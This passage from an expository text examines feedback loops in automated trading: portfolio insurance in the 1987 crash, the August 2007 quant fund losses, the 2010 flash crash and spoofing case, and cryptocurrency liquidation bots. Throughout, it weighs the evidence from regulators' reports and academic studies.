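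Both regulators' conclusions suited the markets they supervised. The CFTC staff defended futures trading, while the SEC wanted futures buyers and sellers to put up more money in advance. But the SEC also identified other causes. Ruder attributed the opening fall on Monday mainly to institutions selling shares, and the fall in the last hour to panic and a lack of buyers. One mutual fund group, which had to repay its customers, sold 17.5 million shares in the first half-hour, nearly three times as many as the arbitrageurs. *Financial Markets* (1988), by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, likewise attributed the crash to economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

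### Would people have sold anyway?

Portfolio insurers' sales measure the effect of their programs only if the same investors would otherwise have kept their shares. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, doubted that they would have. He saw portfolio insurance as a more exact version of the rules investors had long used to sell after a loss. Right after the crash he sent out a questionnaire, which 605 wealthy individuals and 284 institutions answered. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors in the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1988), he reported that 10.2 per cent of the institutions had some policy of selling to limit losses, but only 5.5 per cent used portfolio insurance. Among the individuals, who had no formal insurance programs, 10.1 per cent had such a policy.

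About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions recalled thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before 19 October. Shiller concluded that many investors were ready to read a sharp fall as the start of a crash. On this account, human decisions as well as computer programs created the feedback, and the same fear may have made portfolio insurance popular.

The survey is better evidence that such attitudes were common than of how much selling they caused, because it counts all investors equally, whatever their size. The 5.5 per cent is about 16 institutions, and three firms made most of the insurers' sales on the day. People who have just lived through a crash may also overestimate how much they had thought about 1929 beforehand. None of the individuals and only three institutions mentioned the takeover tax, which the Brady Commission had named as a trigger. That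 isn't strong evidence against the commission, because a few specialists in takeover shares could have started the fall without most investors noticing the reason.

Pension funds that bought portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. The amount insured more than quadrupled during 1987. Without the programs, some of these funds would have had fewer shares to sell, and the market might not have risen so far before the crash. This is another reason to doubt that the programs only made an old habit more exact.

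### Countries without the programs

In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), the finance professor Richard Roll compared stock markets in 23 countries. Share prices fell in all of them that month, and by more than 20 per cent in 19. Computer-directed trading was common in only five of the countries, including the United States, and prices in those five fell less on average than in the rest. Roll found that a country's usual sensitivity to worldwide movements in share prices explained the size of its fall better than the way its exchange worked.

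Markets in other countries may have been following New York. Ruder said that American markets had mostly led the others that month. If so, portfolio insurers could have contributed to a fall in Sydney without selling shares there.

The timing only partly supports this reply. London's main index was down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, and it lost almost 22 per cent over Monday and Tuesday. So nearly half of London's fall came before the insurers' heaviest day of selling. But a storm had closed the London market on Friday, and on Monday its investors were also reacting to Friday's losses in New York, which insurers had contributed to.

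Roll's comparison shows that a market can crash without portfolio insurance of its own. It is much weaker evidence that portfolio insurance had no effect in the United States, because the countries differed in many ways besides their use of these programs. A market that used the programs and fell less than its neighbours might have fallen even less without them.

### What shares of volume leave out

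Every sale has a buyer, so a list of who traded does not show who moved the price. A portfolio insurer's sale at two o'clock may have replaced one that a frightened pension manager would have made at three. Trading volume also leaves out investors who did not buy because the low price of futures alarmed them, though their absence may have mattered as much as a sale.

The inquiries measured one part of the branching ratio λ, how much selling a fall in prices would force, but not the other, how far that selling lowered prices. The formulas required sales of 20 per cent of the insured $60 billion after a 10 per cent fall, or about $1.2 billion per 1 per cent. In the standard model that Leland used for comparison, the insurers' $6 billion of sales would have lowered prices by 0.012 per cent, which makes λ about 0.002. If those sales caused the whole fall of about 20 per cent, λ is 4. Managers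 who ignored their models reduced the actual rate of selling on Monday to about $0.3 billion per 1 per cent, but that lowers the upper figure only to 1.

The CFTC staff tried to narrow this range by checking whether prices recovered. They reasoned that prices should bounce back if a technical loop had pushed them too low. A week after the crash, the Dow was only 55 points above its Monday close. But the lack of a recovery also fits Gennotte and Leland's model, in which buyers mistake forced selling for a sign of bad news, so it does not rule out a large effect.

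## Simulated portfolios and the fund losses of August 2007

From Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful computer-run share funds suffered record losses. On Friday, most of the price movements behind those losses reversed. CFTC staff had looked for a rebound in prices after the 1987 crash and had not found one. The press reported that one Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30 per cent in a week. The bank's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should never happen by ordinary statistics.

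The funds kept their positions secret, so the best-known account, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), relies on a simulated portfolio. Khandani and Lo, who were outsiders to the funds and worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called their conclusions tentative. Lo was also chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex, an investment firm that helped pay for the research.

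### Similar funds without copying

Most of the funds that lost heavily were market-neutral, meaning they tried to make money whether the market rose or fell. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of one group of shares and shorts $100 million of another. If all the shares fall by 10 per cent, it loses $10 million on the first group and gains $10 million on the second. If the first group does 2 percentage points better than the second, the fund makes $2 million whether the market rises or falls.

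A $2 million profit is a return of 2 per cent if the fund has $100 million of its own capital, but 8 per cent if it has only $25 million. Leverage is the total of the long and short positions divided by capital, so it is 2:1 in the first case and 8:1 in the second. Higher leverage increases percentage losses by the same factor.

These funds could end up with the same shares without copying each other. Their researchers searched the same historical data and tended to find the same patterns, for instance that shares priced low relative to the company's book value do better on average. Many also used risk software from the same few suppliers.

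Khandani and Lo describe a thought experiment in which several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, odd-numbered shares fall and even-numbered shares rise. All the other funds then lose money because they hold the same positions, whether or not the rule is any good.

### Reading liquidations from a simple strategy

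The strategy that they simulated buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. If *R*ᵢ is yesterday's return on share *i*, and *R*ₘ is the average return on all *N* shares, then the weight of share *i* in today's portfolio is

*w*ᵢ = −(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)/*N*.

Suppose there are three shares, and yesterday A rose 5 per cent, B rose 2 per cent and C fell 4 per cent. The average is +1 per cent, so the weights are −4/3, −1/3 and +5/3 per cent, which add up to zero. For every $100 of C it buys, the strategy shorts $80 of A and $20 of B. If C rises 2 per cent today, A falls 1 per cent and B is unchanged, the profit is $2.80. If instead C falls another 2 per cent, A rises another 1 per cent and B is unchanged, the loss is $2.80.

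The strategy thus earns money when prices reverse and loses money when the previous day's movements continue. When a large fund spends several days closing its positions, the shares it sells keep falling and the shares it buys back keep rising. Heavy losses in the simulation can therefore be a sign that someone is liquidating a portfolio.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Strategy at 2:1 leverage | Strategy at 8:1 leverage |
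|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The index rose on the two days when the losses began, fell sharply on Thursday, and ended the week about 1.5 per cent higher.

The 8:1 column uses an estimate of leverage, because Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' borrowing. Before trading costs, the strategy earned 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 but 0.15 per cent in 2006, as more money went into trading the same patterns. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to match the strategy's 1998 return at 2:1, and assumed that managers had borrowed that much. A manager who borrowed less than competitors would have reported lower returns and might have lost clients.

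The strategy lost most among medium-sized companies, up to 9.3 per cent in three days without extra leverage. Among the smallest tenth of companies, it made money on all three days. One would expect this pattern if funds of this kind were selling, because the smallest companies' shares are too hard for them to trade in bulk and the largest offer them little profit.

Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on August and September 1998, when Russia's default ruined several large bond funds. They saw no sign of stress in shares that August, although the strategy lost 1.62 per cent on the last day of the month. It made four times as much the next day and had no run of losses like that of 2007. They suggest the difference arose because by 2007 more firms held both kinds of investment, and the share funds were larger and had borrowed more.

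### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They ranked the companies in the S&P 1500, a broader index, by five measures that such funds commonly use. Three compare the share price with book value, earnings or cash flow, and two measure momentum in the share price or in earnings. For each measure, a simulated portfolio bought the top tenth of companies and shorted the bottom tenth. If a real fund with similar holdings was selling, the simulated portfolio should lose value at the same time.

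On Wednesday 1 August, between about 10:45 and 11:30, the portfolios based on book value and earnings suddenly dropped while the other three rose a little. Khandani and Lo inferred that somebody was closing positions similar to the first two portfolios and opposite to the other three. A longer unwind began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about one o'clock, with the largest effects among financial companies. These times are approximate because Khandani and Lo identified them partly by looking at charts. The date of the first losses depends on the choice of shares. Among the S&P 1500 companies, the loser-buying strategy was already down 0.30 per cent on Monday, although it gained that day in the wider sample.

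The three portfolios based on book value, earnings and cash flow had been falling slowly since early July. That might only mean that investors were avoiding cheap shares, which often belong to companies in difficulty, as credit became scarcer. To test this, Khandani and Lo checked whether trading was unusually heavy in the shares at either end of the five rankings. The rankings accounted for more than 10 per cent of the differences in trading volume between companies in early August, but never more than 5 per cent before July. This is the best evidence in either paper because it comes from real trades, though it does not show who was trading or distinguish purchases from sales. The pattern continued into the autumn, which suggests that funds kept reducing these positions long after the losses had stopped.

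The same amount of trading had also begun to move prices more. On 26 July the estimated price impact, *k* in the branching ratio, was about one and a half times its level on 2 July.

The second paper also tries to explain why the losses became much worse on Wednesday 8 August. Market makers are traders who buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy, for a small profit each time. Khandani and Lo imitated them with a strategy that bought the shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes, shorted those that had risen most, and held both for five minutes. It made money in July, lost a little on Monday and Tuesday, and on Wednesday lost an average of 0.19 per cent every five minutes. By 2007 many market makers were hedge funds with no duty to keep trading. Khandani and Lo think that some of these funds responded to their losses on Monday and Tuesday by withdrawing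 their money from Wednesday on.

They give two reasons, and neither is strong. The first is that trading in four of the five kinds of portfolio was not much heavier on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, so something else must have made prices move further. The second is a jump in price impact, but it came on Friday, two days after the supposed withdrawal and on the day prices recovered. The simulated losses don't show which explanation is right, because either heavier selling or a lack of buyers would produce them.

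### The unwind hypothesis and its rivals

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis, in its original form, begins with a bank's trading desk or a fund with many kinds of investment that had lost money on American mortgages and needed to raise cash or reduce risk. It sold its market-neutral share portfolio because shares are easy to sell. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses for the rest. By Thursday evening the selling had finished, or new buyers had noticed the unusual prices.

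The timing fits, since funds work out their July results in the first days of August. The index rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary share funds were probably not the main sellers. Thursday is harder to interpret, because the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three mortgage-related funds that day, and central banks lent heavily to calm the markets. Bad news may have caused much of Thursday's fall in the index.

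Friday's rebound is good evidence against another possible explanation, that the funds' models had stopped working because the patterns they relied on had disappeared. A lasting change in what shares were worth would not have reversed within a day.

A third explanation does not need a large forced seller. Several managers may have read the news about mortgages and each decided to borrow less, unaware of how many others held the same shares. The mortgage news would then have been a common trigger for the first sales, and feedback would have taken over once prices moved. Khandani and Lo concede that they cannot tell this apart from a forced sale. Simulated returns look the same in both cases because they record how far prices moved, not who sold or why. In 2007 the two economists wrote that some people in the industry knew the answer, but a year later they doubted that even the participants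 had seen the whole picture.

It is also uncertain how much of the selling was automatic. Computers chose the shares and sent most of the orders, since hardly anyone could adjust thousands of positions a day by hand. But Khandani and Lo mention that the decision to shrink a portfolio could have come from a stop-loss rule, a lender's limit or a worried risk manager. They suppose that most of the affected funds cut their positions before the market opened on Thursday. That timing would fit people reviewing the day's results better than programs reacting within seconds, but they had no fund records to check it against.

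### Why holding on paid

The simulated returns show what cutting positions cost. Suppose a fund began the week with $100 million of capital, $400 million of long positions and $400 million of short positions, and earned the strategy's returns.

| What the fund did | Capital on Thursday evening | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Kept $400 million on each side | $74.6 million | $98.3 million |
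| Went back to 8:1 leverage every evening | $76.4 million | $94.5 million |
| Halved its positions on Wednesday evening | $80.3 million | $92.2 million |
| Halved its positions on Thursday evening | $74.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Closed all its positions on Thursday evening | $74.6 million | $74.6 million |

A fund that cuts its positions after a loss has less invested when prices recover, so it earns back only part of what it lost. Even a fund that only kept its leverage constant lost about three times as much over the week as one that left its positions unchanged.

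On Thursday evening, though, the fund that had halved its positions on Wednesday looked the wisest. Nobody could know that the selling was about to end, and after two more days like Thursday, the fund that held on would have had about half its capital left. Khandani and Lo describe the cuts as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Cutting positions reduced each fund's own risk, but the combined selling increased everyone's losses.

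To keep its positions until the rebound, the fund also needed a lender that would tolerate higher leverage. With $74.6 million of capital and $800 million of positions, its leverage had risen to nearly 11:1 without any new borrowing. A lender that insisted on 8:1 would have forced it to close about a quarter of its positions just before the rebound. Lenders can check the value of exchange-traded shares at any moment, so a one-day loss can be enough for them to end a loan. But visible prices probably also helped buyers spot bargains, and Khandani and Lo suspect that assets without a public price would have taken much longer to recover.

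### Crowded positions since then

A position is crowded when so many funds hold it that they cannot all leave without moving the price against themselves. Quantitative funds that trade shares lost money again in June and July 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated their loss at 4.2 per cent, while the American market rose by about 8 per cent. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) attributes part of the loss to funds leaving crowded positions. Shares that many investors had shorted rose, and those that were also volatile or easy to trade rose by more than a standard model, which counts the effect of each feature separately, would predict.

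MSCI also reports that shares at the extremes of several common rankings had begun to move together less, as one would expect if funds were closing shared positions. But this measure averages over 63 trading days, so it can also fall because older days drop out. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, and it sells risk models and measures of crowding.

The losses of 2025 built up steadily over about eight weeks, and no three-day plunge followed. In the last week of July, funds regained around 30 per cent of that month's losses, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). If MSCI is right, funds can leave crowded positions at a loss without setting off a cascade, but nobody outside the funds knows whether they had borrowed less than in 2007 or just sold more slowly.

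## Account-level records of the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, futures on American shares fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators had a record of every trade in the market where the fall began, including the accounts on both sides, whereas outsiders had to infer the fund losses of August 2007 from a simulated portfolio. The main official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which CFTC and SEC staff published in September 2010.

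The fall began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to keep their holdings very small. Some work much like market makers, but no trader in the E-mini had a duty to keep offering prices, however bad conditions became.

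### From 2:32 to 3:08

Traders were already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe. By half past two, New York time, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its target was to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

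At first, high-frequency traders, other short-term traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs all bought the contracts. The arbitrageurs bought cheap futures and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. As in 1987, their trades spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped by 3 per cent. Few long-term buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began buying contracts and reselling them to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot potato" effect.

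At 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. It takes effect when the next trades would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

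In the stock market, some companies' shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares used programs that paused after unusually large price moves so that people could check the data. With these programs paused, there were few buyers for the shares on sale. Many of the sell orders were stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once a share falls to a set price, so each further fall triggered more of them.

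Some orders then traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in a few large companies traded at one cent, and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 different stocks and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level, and most stocks had recovered too.

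The exchanges cancelled those 20,000 trades. Sales at half price stood, because they fell short of the 60 per cent threshold. The prospect of cancellation also made buying riskier. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 when they had been worth $40, and resold them at $30. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the firm must buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver what it sold at $30, and it loses $10,000.

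### Selling in proportion to volume

Selling a fixed share of volume is a common way to avoid disturbing a market. If trading is heavy, there are presumably many buyers, so the program can safely sell more. This reasoning fails when the volume comes from traders reselling the same contracts to each other.

Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *h* times in total before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + *hS*, and in the next minute the program sells

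0.09 × (10,000 + *hS*) = 900 + 0.09*hS*.

Each contract sold therefore obliges the program to sell another 0.09*h*, which is the branching ratio λ of this loop.

| Times each contract changes hands | λ | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
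| 12 | 1.08 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | no limit |

If buyers keep what they buy, the program hardly affects its own pace. If each contract it sells changes hands six times, it sells about twice as fast, and at twelve times it speeds up until it runs out of contracts. The formula doesn't include price, so the program would have sold just as fast in a rising market with the same volume, unlike a portfolio insurer in 1987, which sold because prices had fallen.

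The record only partly supports the claim in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the staff report came out, that this loop produced the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the pause came, or some 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. Faster selling therefore cannot by itself explain the fall. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had returned, so each sale moved the price less.

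The timing of the fast traders' final burst also weakens this explanation. Fourteen seconds of heavy trading raise a one-minute total only gradually, so much of the extra selling triggered by the higher total probably came after the pause.

A better comparison is the fund company's own sale of similar size in the twelve months before the crash, which it carried out partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the program used on 6 May, but a sale spread over five hours gives long-term investors time to notice that futures are cheap.

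### Sorting 15,000 accounts

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2017) uses the exchange's own audit trail for 3 to 6 May 2010. For each trade, the audit trail gives the buyer's and seller's accounts, the second in which they traded, and the order of trades within that second. It also records which side was aggressive, meaning that it accepted an offer already waiting in the market. These records make it possible to follow a group's holdings through the day and distinguish heavy trading from net buying. For the 1987 crash, CFTC staff had worked from a survey of large firms and data at half-hour intervals.

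More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days, and none of them had a label saying what kind of trader it was. The economists sorted them by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it

- traded at least ten contracts on one or more of the days,
- ended each day with a net position averaging no more than 5 per cent of what it had traded, and
- kept its minute-by-minute position, on average, within about 0.5 per cent of its daily trading from where it ended the day.

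They called the sixteen most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. They classed accounts as Fundamental Buyers or Sellers if their net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15 per cent of their trading volume. These were most likely institutions that meant to keep their positions. Most of the remaining active accounts were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that included arbitrageurs.

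The sixteen accounts made about 34 per cent of all trades by volume before the crash, but their combined net holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The Market Makers' combined net holdings never exceeded 1,500. On the three earlier days, these small holdings were partly a result of the sorting, which selected accounts with small positions. The small holdings on 6 May are a real finding, because an account kept its category that day however much it held.

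During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Intermediaries could take only a fraction of these contracts. Opportunistic Traders bought most of them, probably while selling shares in New York. The E-mini market therefore had very little capacity to hold unwanted contracts, despite heavy trading. The sell program tracked only volume, which made the market look deep.

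### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the intermediaries behaved differently in the crash by comparing each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with price changes in the same second and the twenty before it. On normal days, High Frequency Traders bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, then reversed direction within about ten seconds. Market Makers did the opposite in the short run, buying as prices fell.

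The High Frequency Traders' trading pattern was almost the same during the fall as before it. The Market Makers' pattern changed, and some did not trade at all that day. But the Market Makers who had bought early in the fall held their contracts until after the pause, while the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause.

The sixteen accounts also tended to trade just before a price moved. On the three earlier days they made 34 per cent of aggressive sales overall, but 55 per cent of the last hundred contracts sold before the best available price dropped and only 15 per cent of the first hundred sold after the drop. Their behaviour on 6 May was similar. This pattern fits traders who react slightly faster than others and trade at the last good prices. In a calm market, this costs slower traders a fraction of a tick (the smallest possible price move, worth $12.50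 a contract). When hardly any buy orders are left, it uses up the remaining ones.

The results suggest that the fast traders did not start the fall and did not change their behaviour to absorb it. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders "contributed to" the crash by demanding to trade at once, ahead of others. In the published version, they made the narrower claim that the traders' pattern did not change. Both claims can be true, because traders' usual behaviour can make a fall worse.

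The test also has limited power to detect a brief change. The fall lasted about 800 seconds, and averaging over the whole period could hide a difference in the last 15 seconds, which mattered most.

The academic study does not independently confirm the official one. CFTC and SEC staff based part of their description of the futures market on the academic study's first version, and all four of its economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Because the data are confidential, the economists published results only for groups of accounts, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much the way they sorted accounts into groups affected the findings.

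### Was the sell program too small to matter?

CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected to the staff report the day after it appeared. The 75,000 contracts were about 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the E-mini and less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran. The program sold more than half of them as prices rose. CME considered the sale a legitimate hedge carried out in an ordinary way, though it also had an interest in defending its market and its customers.

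The figures are correct, but share of volume is a poor measure of the program's effect, because a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume will make up about 9 per cent of volume whether or not it does harm. The gap between long-term selling and long-term buying is more informative. During the fall it was about 34,000 contracts, and the program sold about 35,000. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same.

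That is a strong condition, because other investors might have sold more if prices had been higher. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to European news, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the program had its full effect.

In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If arbitrageurs stop trading, perhaps because they no longer trust the prices they see, sellers in Chicago lose access to buyers in New York.

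This explanation is compatible with a large role for the program. Selling the same 35,000 contracts could do little damage while arbitrageurs were buying but a great deal once they stopped. If the arbitrageurs were among the buyers who came back after the pause, the explanation would also help account for why faster selling did not stop the recovery.

Menkveld and Yueshen also found that about half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. This contradicted Nanex, a company that sells market data, which had argued that the fund's program never made aggressive sales and only posted offers for others to accept.

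### Orders that never traded

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Traders in the E-mini can see the waiting orders up to ten price steps either side of the last trade, but not who placed them, and many programs treat a large number of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the market and moved them whenever the price came close, so they almost never traded.

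According to the criminal complaint, Navinder Sarao's sell orders were worth $170 million to $200 million for much of 6 May and made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all visible offers to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

His orders may have discouraged buyers in the hours before the crash and so helped thin the market, but they explain the crash itself less well. They amounted to at most about 3,600 contracts, none of which traded, while the fund company sold 35,000 during the fall. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest drop, and he spoofed on many other days without a crash. The last point applies to some degree to every factor that afternoon, since large hedges and nervous markets are also common.

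The case exposed a gap in the audit trail that Kirilenko and colleagues used. They state that it contained only completed trades, so they could not see orders that did not execute. In such data, a trader who influenced the market through cancelled orders would have looked like a minor participant. Prosecutors charged the trader in this case nearly five years after the crash.

### Similar limits, different programs

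The traders running the sixteen fast accounts were all reluctant to hold contracts. If sixteen traders each refuse to hold more than 250 contracts and all reach that limit, one can get rid of a contract only by selling it to another, who must first make room. They can trade thousands of contracts this way without absorbing any more of the sale. This can happen even if their software differs, as long as their limits are small compared with the sale.

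Nobody has shown that the high-frequency traders used the same software. Their positions moved in similar ways as a group, but the published results are not enough to tell whether two particular accounts followed the same rule. The slower Market Makers also had small position limits, but their timing was different.

In the stock market, firms' programs had similar rules for handling doubtful data. Each firm had set its own limit for how far a price could move before its program stopped trading, and an extreme fall crossed many of those limits at about the same time. Stopping was sensible for each firm, because an extreme price might be an error and trading on it could be ruinous. But each withdrawal left fewer buyers, which made the next price more extreme and gave the remaining firms more reason to stop. Some firms kept trading but quoted worse prices.

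Pausing therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. The Chicago exchange stopped all trading for five seconds, so nobody could sell during the pause. In New York, firms stopped trading one by one while sell orders kept arriving. Regulators later introduced trading halts for individual shares, which stop buyers and sellers at the same time.

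## Public ledgers of automated liquidations in cryptocurrency markets

The Chicago exchange's records of May 2010 identify the accounts behind every trade, but they don't show which sales a rule forced. Some cryptocurrency markets also publish this information. They run on a blockchain, a public record of which many computers keep matching copies. The record labels each *liquidation*, the automatic closing of a borrower's or trader's position when its collateral falls below a set level. Liquidations work differently in lending and in futures trading.

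### Loans against cryptocurrency

A lender on a blockchain usually doesn't know who the borrower is, so it asks for collateral worth more than the loan. A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, holds the collateral. Suppose someone deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when ether costs $2,000, and borrows $12,000. If the contract requires collateral worth at least 150 per cent of the debt, the collateral becomes insufficient when ether falls below $1,800. The contract cannot look up ether's price itself, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that copies prices from outside markets onto the blockchain.

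Once the oracle reports a price of $1,790, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. A liquidator who repays $6,000 and receives $6,300 of ether earns $300 before costs. The borrower then owes $6,000 against $11,600 of ether, which puts the collateral well above the required ratio.

Nearly all liquidators are bots. By 2021 they closed more than 70 per cent of eligible positions immediately, according to research cited in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026). If they immediately sell the ether they receive, its price falls and other loans may cross their liquidation thresholds. *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (2025) reviews earlier work that found this kind of feedback in lending markets.

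A single wrong price from the oracle could also make many healthy loans eligible for liquidation at once. Some large platforms use prices averaged over time, which are harder to manipulate but slower to reflect a real fall.

### MakerDAO in March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system that issues Dai, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral of failing loans. Bots called keepers bid in Dai, and the highest bid won when time ran out. A keeper had to own enough Dai to cover its bid and could not use that Dai elsewhere until another keeper outbid it or the auction ended.

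On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, ether lost more than 40 per cent of its value. The fall set off almost 4,000 auctions of collateral worth about $10.4 million, according to *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020). Congestion on the Ethereum network steeply raised the fee for a prompt transaction, and many keepers could not get their bids through. The few whose bids went through had no competition and won with bids of zero. Borrowers normally get back whatever collateral remains after the debt and a penalty are paid, but some got nothing.

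*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reports that about $8 million of ether was sold for almost nothing. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) calculates that MakerDAO's liquidators made $13.13 million over the whole month, and says the bots became faulty because ether's price fell so far. There was little competition at other times too. The 6,762 auctions in that study averaged 2.6 bids each.

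Even with different code, the keepers could still fail together because they all had to send bids through the same network and pay in Dai, which was becoming scarce. Borrowers who wanted to avoid liquidation had to buy Dai to repay their loans, which pushed up its price and made repayment more expensive for the next borrower. A later revision of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) reports that these borrowers paid about 10 per cent above the usual price. At that price, someone who had borrowed 12,000 Dai needed about $13,200 to clear the debt.

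Studies disagree about whether the congestion was an accident. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) claims that attackers deliberately flooded the network with worthless transactions to keep other bidders out, while *An Empirical Study* attributes the congestion to the fall in ether. The dispute can't be resolved from the blockchain alone, because it doesn't record transactions that never went through or what their senders intended. Regulators had a similar gap in 2010, when their audit trail omitted cancelled orders.

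*While Stability Lasts* (2020) describes how the zero bids left MakerDAO with more Dai in circulation than its collateral could support, and how MakerDAO sold newly created tokens to cover the shortfall. MakerDAO also lengthened its auctions to six hours, which gave bids more time to get through.

According to *StableSims* (2022), a later redesign starts each auction at a price based on the oracle and lowers it until someone buys. If the price falls too far, the auction has to restart. Bidders can also use a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction, so they no longer need Dai of their own. These changes remove two of the weaknesses of March 2020, but they make the oracle more important, because it now determines both which loans fail and the starting price of their collateral.

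### Lending liquidations since then

The lending platforms faced a harder test on 10 October 2025, when cryptocurrency prices crashed. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) identified 2,986 liquidation transactions that day. About 57 per cent of the active liquidators used speculative strategies, sending attempts before they could be sure that a new oracle price would make a loan eligible. All the liquidators analysed made money overall. These findings are better evidence of active bidding than anything from March 2020, but a count of successful liquidations leaves out loans that should have been liquidated and were not.

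Liquidation also depends on a few operators. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) found that five liquidators carried out 46 per cent of the 18,750 liquidations in its record of Aave, a large lending platform. The record has no data for 2025, so it cannot show whether the same liquidators dominated in October of that year.

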